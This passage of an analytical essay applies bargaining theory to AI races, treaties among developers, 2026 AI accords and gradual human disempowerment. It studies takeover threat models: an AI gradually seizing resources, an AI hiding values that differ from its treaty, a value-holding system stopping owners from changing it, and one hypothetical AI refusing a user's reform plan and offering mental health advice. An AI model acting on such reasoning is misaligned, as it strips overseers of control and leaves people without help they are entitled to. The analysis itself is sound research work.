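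Rivals can also divide a large promise into small ones. Suppose the two companies split their delay into ten equal steps and go back to racing if either cheats. A company that cheats in one step gains about 0.17 percentage points but loses 0.5 points in every later step. Keeping the promise therefore makes sense as long as the chance of another step is more than one in three. If both companies know which step is the last, both will cheat in it. If they foresee this, they have no reason to keep the promise in the step before it, or in any earlier one. The parties therefore do better if they don't know which step will be the last.

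Small steps help only if progress in AI can be divided this way. If one step could produce a sudden breakthrough, a company might cheat in that step and never need the others. Small steps are harmful when the other party is an AI that is gradually taking over resources, because there is then no point at which resisting is worthwhile, as in Fearon's model of territory.

### Promises that AI systems can check

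People usually have to judge a promise by the character and interests of whoever makes it, but AI systems might be able to inspect one another more directly. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that hands a negotiation to a second AI, which must follow instructions the other side can audit.

Such systems could make commitments that depend on each other. Suppose each company in the race gives its AI authority over whether to delay, with the rule "delay if and only if the other AI is bound by this same rule". Each AI reads the other's instructions, finds the same rule, and delays. Neither company has a reason to change its AI's rule in order to race, because the other AI would then no longer delay, and the company's chance of winning and staying in control would be 20 percent instead of 25.

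This would solve the rivals' problem without a court, but the rule binds only what the AI controls. If a company can secretly train another model elsewhere, its rival would learn nothing about that model from even a perfect audit of the company's AI negotiator. The companies would have to give their AI systems control over all the relevant computers, or rely on inspectors after all. Giving an AI control that its owner can't revoke solves this commitment problem, but it also leaves the owner unable to correct the AI if its rule turns out to be a mistake.

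A commitment that depends on the other side's behaviour can also be predatory. In DiGiovanni, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, one AI commits to demanding everything if it can prove its opponent would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts half or more and fights over anything less. An opponent known to be reasonable does badly against it.

Other commitments are meant to make conflict less damaging. For example, two AI systems could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. If they make the same demands as before, neither loses bargaining power and both avoid the damage of a real war. DiGiovanni calls this a safe Pareto improvement, because it makes every party better off whatever its original strategy. But parties may demand more if they expect failed talks to lead only to a simulated war.

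Simulation would not by itself solve the problem of shifting power. In the two-year example, a simulated war would be worth 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 to the declining side, more than the 1.42 it expects from a real one. But a simulated defeat would not destroy the rising side's army as a real one would, so the rising side could ignore the result next year and get 0.7 by fighting. The declining side should accept the simulation only if the loser can't break its word, and the lack of such a guarantee caused the problem in the first place. DiGiovanni's model of bargaining covers only fully credible commitments, so it can't show whether AI systems will be able to make them.

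### Racing to commit first

Being able to make binding commitments can cause conflict. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. Because each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit before learning that the other has. Their demands then add up to 120 percent, and neither can back down.

Suppose that fighting would leave each with 0.3, and that if neither commits they share the resource equally. The table gives A's payoff first.

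| | B waits | B commits to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A commits to 60% | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 |

If A sees that B has committed, A gives in, because giving in yields 0.4 and fighting yields 0.3. Each therefore wants to commit first. If A doesn't know what B has done, A gains by committing if it thinks B is less than 50 percent likely to have committed. If each thinks the other is 40 percent likely to have committed, both commit and they fight, even though neither has private information about its strength and both would have preferred an equal split.

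Moving first is an advantage, so A and B both have a reason to hurry, which leaves them less time to learn what the other will accept. A might even refuse to look at B's commitments, so that B gains nothing by making them. But B can do the same, and then neither will find out in time that their demands are incompatible. A conditional rule would be safer, such as "demand 60 percent, but accept half if the other side has also committed to more than it can get peacefully". This works only if both sides can verify such rules and neither has already made a cruder commitment.

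The two sides might also disagree about what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that such disagreement could prevent a deal even between aligned and highly intelligent AI systems. In experiments where one person offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses, average offers by Western students usually ranged from 42 to 48 percent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, they ranged from 25 to 57 percent. AI systems from different developers might likewise learn different standards. If one is committed to rejecting less than half and the other to offering no more than 40 percent, they will fail to agree however well they reason. They could discuss which standard to use, but each standard favours one of them, so they would face another bargaining problem.

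The article suggests that developers should address the problem early, while they don't yet know which standard would favour them. They could train their systems to be compatible, or build one system together, but they won't necessarily do so. In a close race, developers may fix their systems' behaviour before they see what their rivals have chosen, like the two AI systems that both demand 60 percent. A clear leader would make coordination easier, since the others could adapt to its choice, but the leader might be strong enough not to need an agreement.

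### What companies and governments promised in 2026

The agreements that American companies and the American and Chinese governments reached in late 2026 contain few of the remedies described so far. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies announced an accord on what the White House calls superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

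On 3 December, officials met the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

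Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to check whether the auditor sees everything important or whether the company acts on the auditor's findings. If the controls work, they could help companies stay able to take back what they delegate to AI. But none of these promises limits how fast a company develops AI, so they do little for a company that would like to slow down but fears that its rivals won't.

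The main penalty for breaking the accord may be the threat of stricter rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, which gives companies a reason to comply if they think the government would do it. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, so companies that believe him have less to fear from breaking their promises.

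Even a law in one country would not be enough to solve the commitment problem between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the subject a few days before the accord. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The commitment problem also appears on the American side. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) says that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

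The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that quickly learns an incident was an accident is less likely to treat it as an attack. Both sides also benefit from using the channel honestly in such cases, so it needs less enforcement than a limit on development would.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi Jinping, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This promise directly concerns what humans hand over to AI, but it is hard to verify, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still taking part in the decision. Each army would gain speed by letting the officer's role shrink, and neither could easily see the other doing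 so.

Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Unlike the other measures, this one doesn't rely on a Chinese promise, and American officials can enforce it against American sellers. It may slow China's progress without slowing America's. If Chinese leaders conclude that they will fall further behind every year, they have more reason to act before the gap widens, like the declining side in the two-year example.

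## Stakes that cannot be divided

Private information and commitment problems can prevent a deal even over something the parties could easily share. The remaining explanation for costly conflict is that the stake is indivisible, meaning that the parties can settle the dispute in only a few ways, often just two, and that sharing the stake would destroy most of its value.

In the example with even odds and costs of 0.1 each, A and B could settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If the stake is indivisible, A's share has to be 0 or 1, and the side left with nothing would rather fight. This happens only if both sides have a real chance of winning. If A would win with probability 0.95, fighting is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to B, so B lets A have the prize.

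A stake can be very valuable and still be divisible. Two countries might want an oil field so badly that the cost of a war seems small by comparison. That narrows the bargaining range, but they can still split the revenue equally.

People may also refuse to divide something they could divide. Breger (2021) writes that for many on both sides of the conflict over Jerusalem, sovereignty is all or nothing, and that some believers think sacred ground loses its sacredness if the other side sets foot on it. Half the site is worth almost nothing to someone who feels this way, and bargaining will fail just as it would over an indivisible object. But such feelings can change. Powell mentions research by Hassner, who finds that as a dispute over territory drags on, people come to see the territory as indivisible, and by Goddard, who thinks that whether they see it that way depends on how the parties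 justify their claims. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* draws on the cognitive study of religion to argue for more optimism about such conflicts.

### Paying the loser, or drawing lots

One remedy is a side payment. If A takes the whole prize and pays B an amount t, A gets 1 − t and B gets t. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer the deal if t is between 0.4 and 0.6. The payment restores the bargaining range, provided A has something else that B values that much. Fearon points out that princes often bought and sold land before the age of nationalism, and that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

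The other remedy is to draw lots. If A and B toss a fair coin for the prize, each expects 0.5, compared with 0.4 from fighting. Powell shows that this works for any odds. If A would win a war with probability p, a lottery that A wins with probability p gives both sides the same chances as the war would, without the damage.

But if A loses the toss, it must choose between accepting 0 and fighting for 0.4, so it wants to fight. B knows this, so the lottery doesn't settle the dispute. Powell therefore argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, since there is always a deal that both sides prefer, and all they lack is a way to make the loser respect it. He compares it to arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the losing party can't go to court anyway.

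Some people would refuse even a binding lottery. Baliga and Sjöström note that pride or ideology can rule out a coin toss. A believer who thinks it sacrilege to toss a coin for a temple does not value a fair toss at half the value of the temple. If no payment would satisfy the believer either, no deal is better than fighting, and a court that could enforce deals wouldn't help.

Parties that accept a lottery could back it with deposits. Suppose each first hands 0.45 to someone neither can attack, and forfeits it by fighting. A loser who fights then ends up with 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, which is worse than the 0 it gets by conceding. Repetition can also make a loser accept the result. Fearon reports that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Suppose each contract is worth 1, a family values each later contract a tenth less than the one before,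 and a fight settles only one contract. A family that has just lost a draw expects 4.5 from all the later draws, but only 4 from fighting over this contract and every later one, so it accepts its loss. Repetition can't help with a prize that can be won only once, because the loser has no later draws to wait for.

### Final control of the most capable AI

Two companies can share an AI system by dividing its working time. Final control, meaning the ability to change what the system is for and to lock others out, is harder to share. If the companies take turns holding it, the first can use its turn to prevent the second from ever getting one.

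Joint control is more promising. The companies could require two keys for any change to the system's instructions and split its computing time equally until both agree to something else. Each would have to help guard the hardware, because one stolen copy of the system could give the thief sole control. They would also respond more slowly than a rival that needs only one key. Alternatively, each could keep its own system on its own territory. That works if neither system can overpower the other, but keeping the systems roughly equal requires limits on development that are hard to enforce.

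The stakes can be too large for one company to compensate another. A company that expects AI to produce most of the world's future wealth would need to pay its rival about 40% of that wealth, far more than it owns today. It could promise to pay later, but by then it might be too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

A lottery might be easier to enforce here than in other disputes. Once the winner has taken control, the loser's chance of winning a fight might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, so the loser would do better to give in. The dangerous period is between the draw and the handover, when the loser can still get 0.4 by fighting.

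Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a "value handshake", in which AI systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Such a successor could enforce a lottery, a division of computing time or a schedule of payments without a court. Clifton warns that designing systems transparent enough for this may take time that a developer in a close race might not have.

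Whether the treaty transfers power to AI also depends on who can change the successor's instructions. Humans still have power over the resources the treaty governs if the owners can amend it together, but if nobody can amend it, the owners have settled their dispute by transferring power to AI, even though humans chose the AI's goals.

### The values built into the system

Groups that disagree about an AI's values can divide what is at stake. A single system needs a single set of goals, but those goals can include a compromise. If one group wants more forests and the other wants more cities, the system can give each group half of the land.

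Dividing land works less well when people care about what happens everywhere. Suppose one group thinks nobody should keep animals on factory farms, and the other wants cheap meat. Dividing the land would let the farms continue on the second group's half, which the first group would still find terrible. The first group might instead give up part of its land in return for a ban on such farms. If both groups think the issue is too important to trade, their only remaining option is a lottery.

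Taking turns is a poor solution because a system that holds one group's values this decade has reason to stop its owners from changing them in the next, or to use up the resources before they do. With other kinds of deal, the AI's values help with enforcement, because a system that wants what the treaty requires will comply unless someone retrains it. The parties would have to check that the system does want this, and an AI that wanted something else would have reason to hide it.

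### A state's sovereignty

States can give up parts of their sovereignty while keeping the rest. A government could admit foreign inspectors to its data centres and still run its own courts, taxes and army. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists shared control and side payments among the ways around indivisibility. The final say is harder to share, because a government that can leave a joint authority whenever it likes hasn't promised very much, while giving up the right ever to leave means permanently losing some sovereignty.

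Fearon thinks the obstacle to compromise in disputes like these is usually domestic politics. When France and Prussia went to war over which prince should take the Spanish throne, he notes, probably nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate. This would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. Nationalism later made it harder for leaders to trade territory as well. A government that put its independence to a coin toss would face the same trouble, and if it lost, it would still have an army with which to resist the result.

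States still usually divide sovereignty with borders, which armies on both sides enforce. AI weakens this arrangement if a state with much better systems can disable its neighbour's defences or control the neighbour's economy from abroad. Two states might then agree on their border and still fight over who builds the stronger AI.

### Human survival

A person's own survival is indivisible. People cannot take turns surviving, and compensation is useless to the dead. Someone who loses a lottery for their life has no reason to respect the result if resisting offers any chance of survival, and the threat of losing a deposit would not deter them.

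However, the other side rarely wants human deaths for their own sake. An AI may want land and energy, which can be divided. If humans need 2 percent of resources to survive and could get the equivalent of 40 percent by fighting, they would only accept a deal worth at least 40 percent, which is more than enough to keep them alive.

The minimum becomes important when humans are weak. Suppose they would win a war with probability 0.01, and the AI would lose only 0.001 of all resources in it. War is then worth 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989 to the AI, so it will give up at most 0.011 to avoid fighting. Humans can't live on 0.011 and would rather take their 0.01 chance of victory, so no division satisfies both sides.

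A lottery could in principle help. If humans got their 0.02 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, the AI would expect 0.99, slightly more than from war, and humans would have an even chance of survival instead of 1 percent. But the agreement would fail once both sides knew the result, because humans would fight if they lost the draw, and the AI would fight rather than give up the 0.02 if humans won it.

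Goldstein limits his bargaining model to AI with roughly human-level power for a similar reason. He writes that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. Joint control or a separate territory could protect humans only if they arranged it while they could still defend it, or if something stronger than the AI enforced it.

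### Does a bigger prize help?

AI might make the total so large that fighting over shares would be pointless for people who value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Suppose someone values y units at y/(1 + y), so that one unit is worth 0.5 and no amount is worth more than 1. If there is one unit in total, an even chance of getting all of it is worth 0.25, the same as a guaranteed third of a unit. If there are 1,000 units, an even chance of getting all of them is worth 0.4995, the same as a guaranteed share of just under one unit, or about 0.1 percent of the total. Two such people would both prefer almost any split to a fight, even if fighting used up no resources.

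Growth gives a party much less reason to bargain if it values every additional unit equally. Such a party values a certain 500 units the same as an even chance of 1,000. If the prize grows a thousandfold while war damage stays the same, the damage falls from 0.1 of the prize to 0.0001, and the bargaining range narrows to between 0.4999 and 0.5001 of the prize.

Growth doesn't make it easier to reach a deal with a party that wants sole control. Suppose it values sole control at 1 and shared control at 0.2, however large the total. It will choose a fight worth 0.4 over sharing control, though it would prefer a binding coin toss for sole control, worth 0.5, to the fight. If the other side cares only about wealth, one could take control and the other most of the resources, but this works only if the party in control can't take the resources back.

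Training could give some AI systems similar preferences. Clifton points out that selecting agents for outperforming their opponents rewards those that accept a loss to inflict a larger one. Like Carlsmith's locusts, such an agent would count part of the damage as a gain, though Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to be so spiteful that it would lose nothing overall by fighting.

### When both sides ask for 0.6

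Bargaining can also fail because a prize can be divided in too many ways. Krueger gives this as another reason leaders might not coordinate to keep control of AI, because cooperation usually creates gains and nobody knows the correct way to share them.

Suppose two companies can share a surplus of 1, and each would get 0.4 from a conflict. A asks for 0.6 because it supplied 60 percent of the computers. B asks for 0.6 because it supplied 60 percent of the researchers. Like the two AI systems that each committed to 60 percent, they fight over demands that add up to 1.2, and they lose 0.2 of the surplus. They make these demands because each thinks its own contribution matters more, not because they were racing to commit first.

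Asking for 0.6 can be reasonable. Suppose A and B make their demands at the same time and fight if the total exceeds 1. If B might ask for 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, A does better by asking for 0.6 than for 0.5 whenever it thinks B is more likely to ask for 0.4 than for 0.5. B can reason the same way about A.

Theory doesn't give a single correct answer. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares Nash's rule, which Mohseni's model adapts, with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A can use the whole surplus but B can't use more than half, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule gives each of them 1/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A 2/3 and B 1/3, so each gets two thirds of its maximum. If A follows the second rule and B the first, they claim 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to more than the whole surplus.

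*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) proposes reducing such clashes between separately trained systems by building systems that can follow different rules in different circumstances. An adaptable system would avoid many clashes, but a rival that knew it would adapt could insist on whichever rule favoured the rival.

A lottery is easier to enforce here than over an indivisible prize. The companies could toss a coin to decide who gets 0.59 and who gets 0.41. Each would get 0.5 on average, and the loser would still have slightly more than the 0.4 it could get by fighting. But they would first have to agree on the odds, and A might argue that its computers entitle it to better than an even chance.

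## People and interests left out of the bargain

Two companies that agree on everything may still fail to keep humans in control, because the rest of their industry carries on as before. Even a deal that includes every company can leave out the people who suffer most of the harm it causes.

### Ten firms and a treaty

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to hand control of their business to AI. A firm that does so gains 1, because it no longer waits for human decisions. But each handover also makes it harder for people to correct the economy as a whole, so each of the ten firms loses 0.3, including the one that handed over control. A firm therefore gains a net 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by handing over control, whatever the other nine do. If all ten do it, each ends up with 1 − 10 × 0.3 = −2, compared with 0 if none do.

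Suppose the firms can sign a treaty and members always keep their word. Members choose what is best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself, which is to hand over control. If k members hold back, each gives up 1 and avoids 0.3k of harm, so holding back benefits them only if k is at least four.

| Firms that hold back | Each of them gets | Each other firm gets | All ten together |
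|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −2 | −20 |
| 3 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −14 |
| 4 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −12 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −10 |
| 8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −4 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |

A treaty among four of the ten firms is stable. A fifth firm would go from −0.8 to −1.5 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the four left, the remaining three would each get −2.1 by continuing to hold back and −2 by stopping, so they would stop. The firm that left would then get −2 instead of −1.8, so it stays in. The treaty cuts the ten firms' combined loss from 20 to 12, and the outsiders do better than the members.

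Barrett (1998) derives this result in *A Theory of International Cooperation* for countries with a shared environmental problem. If restraint costs a country c and benefits every country by d, the number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d. Here c/d is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so there are four members.

Barrett also finds that countries cooperate least when cooperation would help them most. If the harm from each handover doubles to 0.6, each of the ten firms ends up at −5 without a treaty, but only two will sign one. If the harm falls to 0.105, all ten will sign, but the treaty leaves each of them only 0.05 better off. A firm stays in a treaty only if the other members would abandon the treaty when it left, and when the harm is large, even a few remaining members have good reason to keep to it.

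The ten firms could threaten to all hand over control if any one of them does, but the threat would not be credible. Once one firm has left the treaty, the other nine get −0.3 each by keeping to it and −2 each by carrying out the threat. A firm that foresees they will overlook the breach will leave and get 0.7. A rule that the treaty takes effect only if all ten sign has the same problem. If nine have signed and one refuses, the nine would rather drop the rule than give up the treaty.

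Economists have studied such agreements since the early 1990s, mostly with climate change in mind. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. It reports that early work, such as *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), found that typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. Later work put the maximum at four under a common set of assumptions about costs and benefits.

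These models usually treat countries as identical. But *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) lets population vary, and in its model a country joins only if the other members together have no more than twice its population. If two countries of 300 million people have already joined, a country of 50 million will stay out. The absence of small countries is less worrying for AI if a few large developers do most of the harm, since an agreement among those developers could achieve a lot without the others. Shulman made a similar point about the great powers. An agreement with many members can also achieve little, since Grabisch and colleagues describe a result in which large agreements form only among countries that contribute little to solving the problem.

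### Getting the outsiders to join

Foresight makes larger treaties possible. So far, a firm that leaves has assumed that the others will stay if they still gain by staying. Suppose instead that each firm expects its departure to start a series of departures that ends with four members. In a treaty of eight, each member gets −0.6. If one left, the treaty of seven would fall apart, because its members would get −0.9 and would rather be among the six outsiders to a treaty of four, who get −0.8. The first firm to leave would also end up with −0.8, so all eight stay.

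Penalties can bring in more firms. Once four firms have joined, any other firm gains 0.7 by staying out, so a penalty slightly above 0.7 would make it worthwhile for all ten to join. Barrett points out that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar plan for AI. An international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, other states would have a strong incentive to join.

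Barrett warns against applying his theory directly to firms within one country, because courts can enforce a contract between them if cooperation is legal. If cooperation is illegal, the firms may not even be able to negotiate openly. A government could also forbid the handover itself, which would have the same effect as a large penalty.

Research on AI agreements has often asked instead how much a state would gain by breaking an agreement it had already joined. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) asks this about a race between two states or blocs. With only two parties, neither can stay out and still benefit from a treaty, because a treaty needs both. Once a third or fourth developer can build dangerous systems, an agreement also has to attract members. The American accord of 2026, for example, had six signatories, none of them Chinese.

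Greenblatt could question the numbers in the ten-firm example. If a firm's owners would lose more than 1 by handing over control, they will refuse without any treaty. Self-interest of this kind helped the Montreal Protocol. Barrett says a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted one even if no other country had followed. An owner who risks losing the whole company to its AI is in a similar position. The ten-firm example fits better when owners can still take back their own company but each handover makes society a little harder to steer.

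With a treaty of four or no treaty, all ten firms end up with less than the 0 each would get if everyone held back. With a treaty of eight, the two outsiders get 0.4 each, so they would lose if everyone held back. If the harm fell entirely on the public, the firms would have no reason to make a treaty with one another. Each handover would benefit one firm by 1 and harm the public by 3, so the public could in principle pay the firm to hold back.

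The Coase theorem, as stated by Baliga and Sjöström (2013) in *Bargaining and War*, holds that rational parties who can bargain freely and pay one another without limits will reach the outcome with the largest total value. But millions of people can't easily negotiate with a firm, and each would prefer that someone else paid.

### Leaders who gain from conflict

Most people leave negotiation to leaders, whose interests may differ from theirs. Suppose a leader keeps 20 percent of whatever her country wins in a conflict, but only 10 percent of what it gets in a settlement, and bears 5 percent of its costs. Each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and conflict costs each side 0.2. For the leader, conflict is worth

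0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.09.

She gets a tenth of whatever her country receives in a settlement, so she rejects any settlement that gives it less than 0.9. The rival country expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from conflict, so it will concede at most 0.7. The two countries therefore fight, although her country would have done better with any share above 0.3.

Compared with an even split, the two countries together lose 0.4 from the conflict, but the leader who chose it gains 0.04. Everyone else in her country loses a total of 0.24, and the rival loses 0.2.

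Her own people could make peace worth as much to her as conflict by raising her share of an even split from 10 to 18 percent, and they would keep 0.41 instead of 0.21. But she would have to believe their promise to give her the larger share, and the leader in Powell's example, who feared losing office if he made peace, had no reason to believe such a promise.

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) measure a leader's bias by dividing the leader's share of the gains from war by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1. If both leaders are unbiased and can rely on promises of peace, some payment between their countries will always prevent war.

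Suppose two countries are equally rich and equally strong, and the winner of a war between them would take 30 percent of the loser's wealth. One leader is unbiased and the other has a bias ratio of 2. If war costs each country 3 percent of its wealth, the biased leader demands a payment of at least 6 percent to keep the peace. The other country will pay at most 3 percent, so they fight. If war costs each country 6 percent, the biased leader will accept 4.5 percent and the other country will pay up to 6 percent, so they can settle. Bias can therefore cause a war even when the leader keeps the same share of a payment as of the spoils of war, as this one does.

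In the peaceful case, the bias helps the leader's country, because the other country pays to avoid a war that an unbiased leader would have had no reason to start. Jackson and Morelli find that when such payments are possible, at least one of two countries will choose a biased leader to get them. Shareholders of an AI company might likewise choose a chief executive who is eager to race, because rivals will offer such a person better terms. This can go wrong if the shareholders choose before they know how strong their rivals are. Jackson and Morelli find that war can occur when countries choose leaders under the same uncertainty.

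### Who controls an institution?

A biased leader at least acts on someone's wishes, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry about states and companies that grow and protect themselves in ways that no individual in them has chosen. The need for human workers has so far kept such institutions in check, even under autocrats, but AI would remove that need. According to the paper, investment in schools and the rule of law helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan after two generations.

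In a later online discussion, Jan Kulveit predicted that institutions will align their AI systems with the institutions' own interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. He compared these people to the British king. Britain's tax authority descends from thirteenth-century customs collectors, when the king had a large say over what they collected and how to spend it. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over the taxes or the spending.

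Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both executed after trying to defy their parliaments, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew they could be executed too. If the history of monarchy is a guide, AI systems would first have to overthrow some governments by force before others gave way peacefully. That would be closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

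In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asked why the people running a government would let its AI serve the state at their expense, when they could see the danger coming and change the system's goals. He also asked why an AI that did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people.

Kulveit thinks both ways of aligning a government's AI lead to trouble. If it serves the state as a whole, officials will eventually approve whatever it proposes. If it serves one person, such as the president, that person becomes a dictator, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. A dictatorship could be terrible, but it would not transfer power to AI, because a human would still direct the resources. Officials approving whatever the AI proposes would transfer power to it only if nobody could change its instructions any more.

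Greenblatt gives a similar answer for companies. He grants that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI as closely as possible to something like a charity's mission statement. But he expects shareholders to vote against this, as they would against anything else that took away their power. If a few organisations still aligned their AIs this way, others could stop them through the courts. Even if those few kept their resources, he argues, they would probably have only part of the total.

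The outcome depends partly on how many people share control. Suppose it costs $1 million to find out whether a company's AI still serves its shareholders, and knowing would save them $100 million. A shareholder with 2 percent of the company would gain $2 million and should pay for the check. If nobody owns more than 0.5 percent, no shareholder would gain more than $500,000, so each waits for someone else to pay. Greenblatt's argument therefore works better for a company with a few large owners than for a country with 100 million voters.

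The economist Mancur Olson made this general point about large groups. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people who use AI without checking its answers. This can make sense for each user, but if most people do it, standards of evidence fall for everyone. Shareholders and voters would then find it harder to notice when something had gone wrong. Hila also cites the philosopher Joseph Heath, who argues that organisations tend to win conflicts of interest with individuals because they can put far more resources into making decisions.

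Voters who notice a costly transfer of power still have to act to stop it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a legal scheme under which AI-run corporations could accumulate wealth. It responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. One participant in the online discussions doubted that voting gives people this much control even now, because a majority in a democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre shut down. Another answered that a large enough majority could probably get a law passed if it cared enough.

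Kulveit also doubts that honest advice would be enough. He imagines an AI that tells its user that people are losing power and that only massive government reform would stop this. The AI then declines to help because the plan might be illegal and government-aligned systems are watching, and it offers mental health advice instead. The user knows about the problem but is no better able to solve it.

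Davidson expects people to protect themselves by having AI systems invest their savings. One participant replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in the leading private AI companies. Another participant pointed out that the same rules would restrict AI investors at least as much, so the gains would go to the few humans with access. A more serious problem is that savings are safe only if the state respects property. Today a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but if AI has taken her job, losing them could leave her with nothing.

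Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand power to badly aligned AI, and that this could be disastrous. But he doubts that human institutions would gradually stop serving any of the people in them if the AI systems reliably did what people wanted. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no large institution has yet run without human workers.

If an institution escaped everyone's control, the result would be wasteful for all the humans involved, including the officials and shareholders who had expected to benefit. But if a few of them stayed in charge, only the people they had shut out would have reason to object.

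### People who cannot take part

Future generations can't object to a bargain made today. Krueger considers a leader who accepts a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI will take over the leader's domain and do as it pleases. Both parties gain, so nothing has gone wrong with the bargaining, but the people who would have lived there afterwards bear the loss.

Suppose the deal gives the leader 1 a year for a hundred years, and refusing it would give the leader and any successors 0.8 a year forever. If the leader values each year 3 percent less than the one before, the deal is worth about 32 to the leader and refusal about 27, so the leader accepts. At 1 percent, the deal is worth about 63 and refusal 80, so the leader refuses. The two options are worth about the same at 1.6 percent.

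Krueger adds that each such deal makes it harder for others to hold out, as in the ten-firm example. A leader who cares about the distant future still has to survive until then, and rivals who have traded that future away have more resources now. Davidson replied that Krueger was assuming misaligned AI, since a leader could hand over to an AI that represented human interests instead. Krueger answered that he was assuming only that people sometimes face a choice between short-term and long-term goals, and that many will choose the short term. He worries that people will knowingly build AI that seeks power, even if they know how to build AI that doesn't.

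People alive today can represent later generations to some extent. Many parents care about their grandchildren, and landowners want their land to keep its value for future buyers. But at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, what happens after the first century accounts for only about 5 percent of the land's value today. A landowner who cared only about the land's price would therefore accept the loss of all human control after a hundred years for a gain of slightly more than 5 percent in that price now.

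Governments can plan further ahead, but their plans may not survive the next election. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US executive order that required companies building powerful AI to share safety information with the government. It lapsed after a change of administration. Future generations would need protection that lasts much longer, and they have nothing to offer today's leaders in return.

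Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could be enormous even if nobody's standard of living ever fell. The people who made the deal would have wasted nothing by their own standards.

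## Who receives what failed bargaining costs

Rivals who fail to reach an agreement lose something by their own standards. Conflict may destroy what they lose or transfer it to other humans or to AI systems. Greenblatt expects AI to receive almost none of it as long as AI systems do what their owners want. We can't judge whether he is right from the size of the loss, because the effects of losing 20 units depend heavily on where those units go.

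### Dividing up a loss

This example uses made-up numbers and doesn't come from any published model. Humans direct 90 of the world's 100 units of resources to their own ends, and AI systems direct 10 to theirs. Some humans quarrel and lose 20 units, while the AI systems take no part.

| What happens to the 20 units | Humans have | AI has | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other humans get all 20 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
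| The quarrel destroys all 20 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| The quarrel destroys 10 and AI gets 10 | 70 | 20 | 22.2% |
| AI gets all 20 | 70 | 30 | 30% |

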